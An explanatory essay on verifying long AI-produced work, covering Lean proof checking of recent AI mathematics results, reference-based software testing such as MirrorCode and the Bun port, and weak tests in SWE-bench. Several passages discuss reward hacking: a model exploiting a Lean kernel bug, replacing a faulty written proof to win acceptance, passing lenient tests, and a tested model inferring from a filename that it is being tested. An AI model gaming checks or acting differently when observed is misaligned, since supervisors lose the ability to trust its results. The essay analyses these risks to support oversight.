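Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof, calculations included, in a form that a computer could check step by step. He expected it to take about 20 years of work. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, about eleven years after he launched it. Checking one part, a large set of inequalities, took roughly 5,000 hours of processor time. Writing out every step made the proof longer, but people no longer had to read it all.

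### How a machine reads a proof

Flyspeck relied on *proof assistants*, which are programs for writing and checking proofs in a formal language. The work has three parts.

1. Someone states the theorem in the formal language, where every symbol has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system supplies a proof in which every inference follows a fixed rule of logic. Ordinary papers leave gaps for the reader to fill, marked by words like "clearly". A formal proof has none.
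3. A small program called the *kernel* checks each inference against the rules. For example, if the proof has established A, and has also established that A implies B, then a rule allows it to conclude B.

The kernel can check a step without information about why it is useful or where the argument is going. The formal language requires each step to name the earlier results it uses, so within the proof, line ten million cannot depend on an unstated choice in line twelve. Hidden early choices are one reason long work is hard for people to review.

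Most recent AI mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, introduces the language with the fact that the square of an odd number is odd. A version of his example fits in three lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
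theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) :=
  fun ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The second line states the theorem that if n is odd, then so is n × n. The third line proves it by using 2k² + 2k in place of k to show that n × n fits the definition, since (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

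The word `ring` in the third line calls a helper program from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The helper works out this algebra in small steps. The kernel then checks the steps, so it would reject a false one whether it came from a faulty helper or an AI system. A supervisor can therefore accept a formal proof from an author who is usually wrong, or even dishonest, as long as the check is sound.

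### What people still have to trust

The soundness of the check depends on the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as checked. The proof exploited a bug, since fixed, in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Such bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proofs, because training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its work would also reward it for exploiting one.

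The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to run several checkers. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The day after Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that several independent checkers had accepted it. For two of these checkers there is also a formal argument, which takes set theory for granted, that no faulty proof can get past them. Lean is also a programming language, so compiling somebody's proof can mean running their code. Volunteers therefore ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

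These precautions also change how errors depend on length. When people read a long proof, the small chance of missing an error at each step adds up to a large chance overall. A kernel goes wrong only where its code is wrong. A longer proof is more likely to hit such a flaw, but a false result passes all the checkers only if each has a flaw that lets it through.

Axioms are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Anyone who added the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Reviewers therefore ask Lean to list everything a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat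 equivalent objects as the same. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems in Alpöge's files depend on nothing beyond these three axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

A person still has to check the statement. Suppose the first line of the example had defined "odd" by n = 2k. With a small change to the third line, the kernel would accept the proof, and the theorem would still be called `odd_square`, but it would be about even numbers. The kernel can't detect this mistake because it has no access to what the author meant.

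Real mistakes can be subtler. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0, and a − b + b does not always equal a. A statement can also contain assumptions that contradict each other. No case then satisfies them all, so the theorem is true but applies to nothing.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

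On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest, experiences a smooth force and develops a singularity while its total energy stays finite. An unreleased model found the proof, running as many agents that could exchange messages. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

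The force is one detail that a reader of the statement has to notice. The official problem has four versions, and settling any of them counts as a solution. Versions A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. Versions C and D say that the flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's result establishes C and D. A reader who took it to mean that a fluid with no outside force can develop a singularity would have misread a correct theorem.

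Until recently, the main obstacle to this sort of checking was the effort of writing the formal proof. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. At that rate, the 166 pages of OpenAI's paper would take 6,640 hours. Cook supposes that a research page needs 20 times the effort, which gives 132,800 hours, nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra took. The comparison is rough, because the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time rather than labour. Still, a written proof of this length, which once only a project like Flyspeck could check, can now be checked in less than a day.

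The written paper was much less useful to people. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. But the Lean code compiled as expected, and Gómez-Serrano said that on that basis there seemed to be a consensus that the result was correct.

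Mathematicians had relied on Lean in this way before. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, still had small doubts about one of his own proofs. Lean (2026), a presentation by the language's developers, reports that Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

In October a report in the Hindustan Times seemed to undermine the consensus on Navier–Stokes. The article, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, said a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge had shown that the Lean verification did not correspond to what was in the paper. The team's study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), makes a narrower argument than the report suggests.

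The study begins by distinguishing two tasks that people call translation into Lean. One is to produce any valid Lean proof of a given theorem, using the written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the written argument itself, keeping the meaning of every definition and step. Only the second can show that the written argument is right.

Bastounis and colleagues, for example, wrote a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). That proof established the theorem, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

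They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes files. One concerns Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, an intermediate result that limits how large one function can be in terms of another function, F, from which it is calculated. The written lemma and the closest Lean version are:

- paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to m derivatives ≤ constant × ‖F‖ up to m + 4 derivatives
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to m derivatives ≤ constant × ‖F‖ up to m + 5 derivatives

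Here N⁻¹F is the calculated function, and the double bars measure how large a function and its derivatives get. The Lean version is weaker because its bound depends on one more derivative of F. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and three is the smallest whole-number power that gives a finite total. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which requires the extra derivative. If the aim was to formalise the lemma as written, this is a documented case of a wrong formalisation.

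In a second example, an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof departs further from the paper. It uses a different method and reaches a different bound, which is hard to compare with the paper's.

Neither discrepancy threatens the theorem. The kernel has checked that the Lean lemmas, weaker or not, are enough to prove the final statement. If that statement matches the official problem, the theorem is true even if the written paper is full of mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the code reflects a real solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

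The discrepancies matter to anyone who wants to use the paper. A mathematician who needs the four-derivative bound for another problem can't cite the Lean code to support it, and the same may be true of other steps that nobody has yet compared with the code. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

Whether the Lean code was a good check therefore depends on what the supervisor wanted to know. The usual procedure is to let an AI system revise its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. If the supervisor only wanted to know whether the theorem is true, it doesn't matter that the system abandoned the original argument. But as a check on whether the paper is right, the procedure is open to a form of reward hacking, because a model given a faulty written proof can succeed only by replacing it.

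Length is also a problem when checking the paper against the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that doing this by hand was delicate and very time-consuming, and they examined only a few estimates in detail. They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that this problem is in a precise sense even harder than deciding whether programs halt. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from agreeing on what one short theorem means.

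Official recognition will take longer than the kernel's check did. Under the Clay institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem on 20 November.

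### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

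Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 manuscripts with a Lean verification, or 22%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. The two figures are consistent if most of the 372 families have one main result, since 42% of 372 is about 156, close to 162.

If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can check whether the theorem is true by running the checker and reading the formal statement. If it has no Lean proof, an expert has to work through the argument. OpenAI has acknowledged that the unformalised results could contain errors. A day after the release, it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because someone had found a sign error in the text of a proof.

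The two groups may differ in other ways. For example, results that build on material already in Mathlib are probably easier to formalise, so the ones with Lean proofs are not a random sample. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs over time, which would allow a cleaner comparison of the same manuscript before and after it gets one. A Lean proof makes the theorem much easier to check but doesn't change the manuscript's length or the work it took to produce. The text may still contain a sign error that the Lean proof avoids, as with the faulty factorisation.

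A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or important either. A mathematician still has to judge both.

### Reading the statement

The kernel checks the proof, but people have to read the theorem and decide whether it matches what they meant. This can be a very small job compared with the size of the proof. In August 2026 Claude agents spent eleven days formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines, and that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran checks himself.

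Even a one-line statement can contain a mistake. If the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed zero, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Kernels protect against errors that make a statement false, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since it may be easy to prove and still look impressive.

A short statement can also depend on a lot of other mathematics. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis is roughly that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. It also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value. To be sure that this is the same conjecture, a reader has to know that Mathlib correctly defines the zeta function and everything its definition uses.

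Several safeguards reduce the risk. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so Alpöge could not choose a convenient wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities put it in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it exactly matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's 17 million lines. This guards against a definition in the new code that changes what a familiar symbol means. Sutherland also looked at whether the proof could be used to derive known equivalents of the Riemann Hypothesis, a test that a badly worded statement would probably fail.

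Experts have more to check when no vetted formal statement of the problem exists. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematical foundations. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. The formal statement has to define what it means for such a theory to exist, which is much harder than saying what Fermat's equation means. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

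## How can software that took weeks to write be checked by running it?

A formal proof lets people trust a theorem without following the argument for it. Few programs come with a proof, but a supervisor can run a program and see what it does without knowing how it works. A program that took a team months to write may give its answer in a second, though how much the supervisor learns from that answer depends on what they compare it with.

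### Tests, references and proofs

The most common outcome check for software is a *test suite*, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs a correct program should give. Somebody usually has to work out each expected output in advance. A stronger check compares the program with a *reference*, a program that already does the same job. The reference supplies the expected output for any input, so a computer can generate thousands of test inputs. A proof that the program meets a written specification on every possible input is stronger still.

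Suppose an AI system has to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year, and it returns this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. The supervisor's test suite covers an ordinary year, a leap year and the year 2000.

| Year | Correct answer | Function's answer | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | Yes |
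| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes | No |

The function passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it divides by 400. Suppose the supervisor also has an older calendar program that gets this right. Leap years follow a 400-year cycle, and the two programs disagree about three years in each cycle. Running both on 400 consecutive years takes a fraction of a second and is certain to expose the bug. Comparing them on 100 randomly chosen years would miss it 47% of the time (0.9925¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47), and on 1,000 randomly chosen years about 0.05% of the time. Much of the value of a reference is that it lets the supervisor make so many comparisons quickly.

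References can be wrong too. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, and Microsoft copied the mistake into Excel so that the two programs would agree about dates. If the supervisor used Lotus 1-2-3 as the reference for the years 1900 to 2099, the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail.

A proof can cover every year at once. The specification could say that the function answers yes exactly when the year is divisible by 4 and either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400. A programmer could prove that a corrected function meets this specification, but not that the faulty one does. However, Britain didn't adopt the 400-year rule until 1752, and 1700 had a 29 February there. The proven function would still mislead a historian working on British records, because the specification left out the rule Britain used before 1752.

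### Rebuilding whole programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, checks much larger programs by comparing them with a reference. An AI system has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example inputs, and a copy of the original program that it can run. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the code. The 25 programs include file utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics.

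The original program is therefore both the specification and the source of correct answers. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and on each test the new version must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. A task counts as solved only if the new version passes every test.

If the AI could see all the tests, it could pass this strict comparison by storing the expected outputs in a table and looking them up, so Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests. It also scores the new program on a separate system without the original, so the new program can't just call it. When the researchers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

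The best-known result concerns gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Its version passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a little-used command for changing date annotations. The task counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI considers the copy nearly perfect. Reading 16,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take a working week, and the reader might well miss the date error.

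Hidden tests also let a supervisor estimate how often a program fails. If a program fails on a fraction f of inputs, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 700 tests, this chance is below 5% if f is more than about 0.43%. If the program passes all 700, the supervisor can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than one in 230 inputs of the kind tested.

This formula doesn't include the program's length, but length can still affect how many tests the supervisor needs. If gotree's 2,001 tests were spread evenly across 40 commands, each command would get about 50. A command that failed on 6% of its inputs would still have almost a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests. A program with twice as many commands would need about twice as many tests to give the supervisor the same assurance about each command. When the original program can supply the answers, adding tests mostly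 means finding more inputs and using more computer time.

At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All three reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts still usually passed at least 90% of the tests. These failures are as much evidence against the horizon divide as the successes are, because the supervisor could clearly tell that the AI hadn't completed the task.

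The public leaderboard now uses a harder version of the benchmark. It covers only the 15 medium and large programs, and the AI must rebuild each one in two programming languages. Models get three attempts at each task, with up to seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that scores on this version are not directly comparable with earlier scores.

All but three of the programs are publicly available, so the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. That possibility matters more for measuring ability than for oversight, since the tests compare the finished program with the original in the same way whether the AI worked the code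 out or remembered it.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raises a different objection, that most of these programs are collections of simple functions with little overall structure. If so, rebuilding gotree is closer to 40 short tasks than to one long one. Epoch AI writes in its description of the benchmark that a full rebuild requires designing the whole program, because the AI has no code to translate piece by piece. Both could be partly right. Commands in a toolkit share code for reading files and storing data, but they probably depend on each other less than the parts of an operating system do.

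### A compiler checked against another compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Its parts depend heavily on each other, and a mistake at one stage can surface much later as a crash in the translated program. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the C language from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, his account of the project, reports that the compiler was 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 over two weeks. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor.

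At first, each agent fixed a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. Once 99% of the tests passed, they moved on to compiling real programs. This worked until they reached Linux, where every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. The only test was whether the kernel worked, and when it failed, the agents had almost no information about where to look.

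Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as the reference. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow the search. Agents could then work on different faults at the same time. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

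A supervisor with a good reference can therefore locate a fault in a long piece of work without reading it. But a working kernel is a limited test of a compiler. Claude's compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all its optimisations switched off. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version came to more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Watching Linux start would not reveal that GCC had compiled part of it.

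Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other parts of the agents' working environment, because agents given a poor check will solve the wrong problem. He also warns that with autonomous systems "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". Reading the code gave information about its quality that the tests did not. In a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, compared the code to a competent textbook implementation. Carlini thought its quality was reasonable but well below that of an expert's code.

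### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program for running and packaging software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 64 Claude agents at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

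The main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026) calls this crucial, because agents could use the tests to find and fix most problems themselves. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner accepted the new version after it passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and after confirming that the tests had actually run.

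The old code served as a second reference. AI reviewers compared the translated files with the originals, and Sumner read a lot of the code side by side. They caught bugs before the tests could, including one that would have made Bun free the same memory twice. The port is therefore evidence for combining tests with code review, not for tests alone.

Even so, the new version had 19 known *regressions*, meaning things that worked before the change and stopped working after it. Some came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, `assert` checks that a condition holds, and Bun's code had also used one to add a file to a list of files to reload. The Rust translation used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the version that users receive. That also removed the step that added the file, so a feature for reloading web pages broke for users,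 though it still worked in the version that developers use for debugging.

In another regression, the new Bun crashed when given text in a certain format with an odd number of bytes, whereas the old one ignored the last byte. The test suite missed this, but anyone using the old version as a reference would have seen the difference by running both on one such file. A third regression would have been harder to find this way. A placeholder value lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, so the two versions behaved differently only on very large projects.

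A strict comparison with the old Bun would also have counted bug fixes as errors. According to Sumner, the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the last Zig release. The team also uses *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes, so it needs no expected outputs. The team already fuzzed parts of the old Bun, and since the port it has extended fuzzing to every parser, the parts of Bun that read code and data files. About 100 billion parser runs led to around 15 proposed fixes.

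Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million-line change, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. But his count includes only regressions someone has found, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

### Software with a proof

Tests and comparisons always leave some inputs untried. Programmers can cover them all by proving that the code meets a specification and having a proof assistant check the proof, as mathematicians do with theorems.

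seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a proof of its correctness in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They proved that its 8,700 lines of C never do anything that its specification doesn't allow. Earlier testing and use had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the work on the proof exposed another 144. Most software that people test and use must have similar undiscovered faults, though these were probably more common in seL4 before the proof than in a mature product.

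Writing the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The specification was about 4,900 lines, more than half as long as the C code, so a supervisor who wanted to know exactly what the proof guaranteed had a lot to read. Klein and colleagues could reduce this reading by proving short, general properties of the specification, such as that one program can't gain access to another's memory without permission.

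The original proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines written directly in processor instructions all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler there. The proof doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take, because the specification doesn't describe timing.

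CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a different guarantee. If it successfully compiles a program, the result behaves in a way that the source program allows. The guarantee doesn't apply if the source program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. It also doesn't cover speed or the separate programs that turn CompCert's output into an executable file. A bug in the source program remains after compilation.

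Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested this guarantee in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compilers produced programs that gave different answers, at least one compiler had to be wrong, so the method didn't need a trusted reference. It uncovered more than 325 bugs, some of them in parts of CompCert that its proof didn't cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proved part of CompCert mistranslated a program. Claude's C compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but a pass rate can't give comparable assurance about programs outside the tests.

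### Short fixes with weak tests

Most everyday programming has neither a proof nor a reference program. When someone reports a bug, the current program is wrong, so the supervisor can't use it to find the right answer. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most cited tests of AI coding, consists of 500 such jobs taken from 12 open-source Python projects. Each job gives the AI a bug report or a request, and the code as it stood before a human programmer dealt with it.

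Most of the jobs are short. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that human annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. METR timed engineers on four of the fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

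A fix counts if the tests that failed before the human fix now pass and the tests that already passed still do. These tests come from the project's own test suite and were written to check one particular fix, not every fix that somebody might propose.

Tests of this kind can be too strict. In one case Brand and Denain describe, the report mentions a bug with negative hours, but the tests also require the right result for negative minutes. An AI could do exactly what the report asked and still fail. Brand and Denain estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were faulty. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and concluded that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. In another audit that year, OpenAI also found faulty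 tests in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

Tests can also be too lenient, which is worse for a supervisor who relies on them to keep bad code out. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

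To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were approved half as often as the human fixes would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

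Maintainers rejected some of the changes for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. They rejected others because the change didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else, which the tests were supposed to catch. The tests can miss new bugs in other parts of the project partly because SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the human programmer changed.

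The maintainers' approval isn't ground truth either, because they rejected a third of the human fixes that had already been accepted. They also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The AI models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

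OpenAI's audit casts some doubt on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR assumed this because its maintainers had found a wrongly rejected change on only one of the 27 issues they looked at. If the tests wrongly reject changes more often than that, METR underestimated how many usable changes the models produced overall. But this wouldn't affect the finding about changes that passed.

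More recent models show a similar gap on Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also considers how well the solution fits the project's design preferences. The July 2026 scores come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026).

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
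| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first by the basic standard and last by the stricter one, so a buyer who looked only at the first column could choose the wrong model. However, the tasteful rate depends partly on a judge's score, and disagreements about taste in research are a reason to be cautious about taste in code.

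Length can't explain why SWE-bench Verified's tests are weak. The human fixes in METR's sample changed an average of about 17 lines, which a maintainer can read in a few minutes. Rebuilding gotree was weeks of work, but its tests covered the program's behaviour far more thoroughly, because running the original program gave the right output for as many inputs as anyone wanted to test. A maintainer might still reject the new gotree as badly organised or hard to maintain. MirrorCode's tests don't measure those qualities, so a supervisor would have to read thousands of lines to judge them.

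## Does length still matter once a task has a good check?

Nearly every check leaves something out. The tests for the rebuilt gotree, for example, didn't cover the quality of its code. A long job could therefore be riskier than a short one even when both have good tests, because the agent makes more small decisions that nobody tests, has more chances to find a way around the tests, and takes more actions that don't show in the finished product. But short tasks have these problems too, so some of the risk may come from the check rather than the length.

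### Small judgements inside crisp tasks

In January 2026 Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that AI systems were getting close to matching people at alignment research, the work of making AI behave as intended. He admitted that his team at Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, but didn't think this had to prevent automation. He said that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time, and that people could make up for a model's poor taste by letting it try many ideas, filtering the findings and having it repeat the most interesting experiments.

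Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, replied that fuzzy judgement is spread throughout the work, so no one can pick it out and check it separately. A model that writes a new code base makes dozens of fuzzy choices, such as how to structure the code so that people can read it, what to plot, and which patterns in the results to mention. Pfau thinks every long crisp task is full of such choices, and that double-checking them all would be too much work for supervisors.

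Pfau also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which gives an example of how small these choices can be. An agent building a test for scheming might name the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model being tested can see the name, it can infer that it is being tested and behave well. The code would still run without errors, and the results would look reassuring.

If a week-long experiment involves 200 choices of this sort and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it will make two wrong choices on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, compared with about 5% for a short task with five such choices. The arithmetic is the same as for errors that a reader misses, but here even a flawless test of the final result won't catch a wrong choice it doesn't cover.

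Leike answered that most of these choices arguably don't matter much. If only ten of the 200 could change the experiment's conclusion, the chance of an important mistake falls to about 10%. But a supervisor who wanted to check only those ten would have to know which they were.

Pfau's other concern is that AI models doing research may share the same blind spots. Human science corrects many of its errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, but a reviewer that is a copy of the first model may miss whatever the first model missed. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, which would let them notice shared errors and instruct the models to avoid them.

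Choosing what to report can ruin an experiment even when every number is correct. Suppose an agent tests 20 variations of a training method, none better than the original, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. If the agent reports only that one, the conclusion is wrong even though the code works and the score is reported accurately. Retesting the winner on fresh data would expose the mistake, so a better check can cover this choice once somebody thinks to add it.

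Short tasks contain untested choices too. Someone who spends ten minutes making a chart must choose where the vertical axis starts, and a bad choice can make a fall of one percentage point look like a collapse. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed their tests, even though these were small fixes.

Alpöge's 17-million-line proof must contain a huge number of choices about how to organise the argument. None of them can make the theorem false, though some may make the proof harder to understand or reuse. A longer task involves more choices, but the check and what the supervisor wants from the work determine how many of them can do unnoticed harm.

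### Passing the check without doing the work

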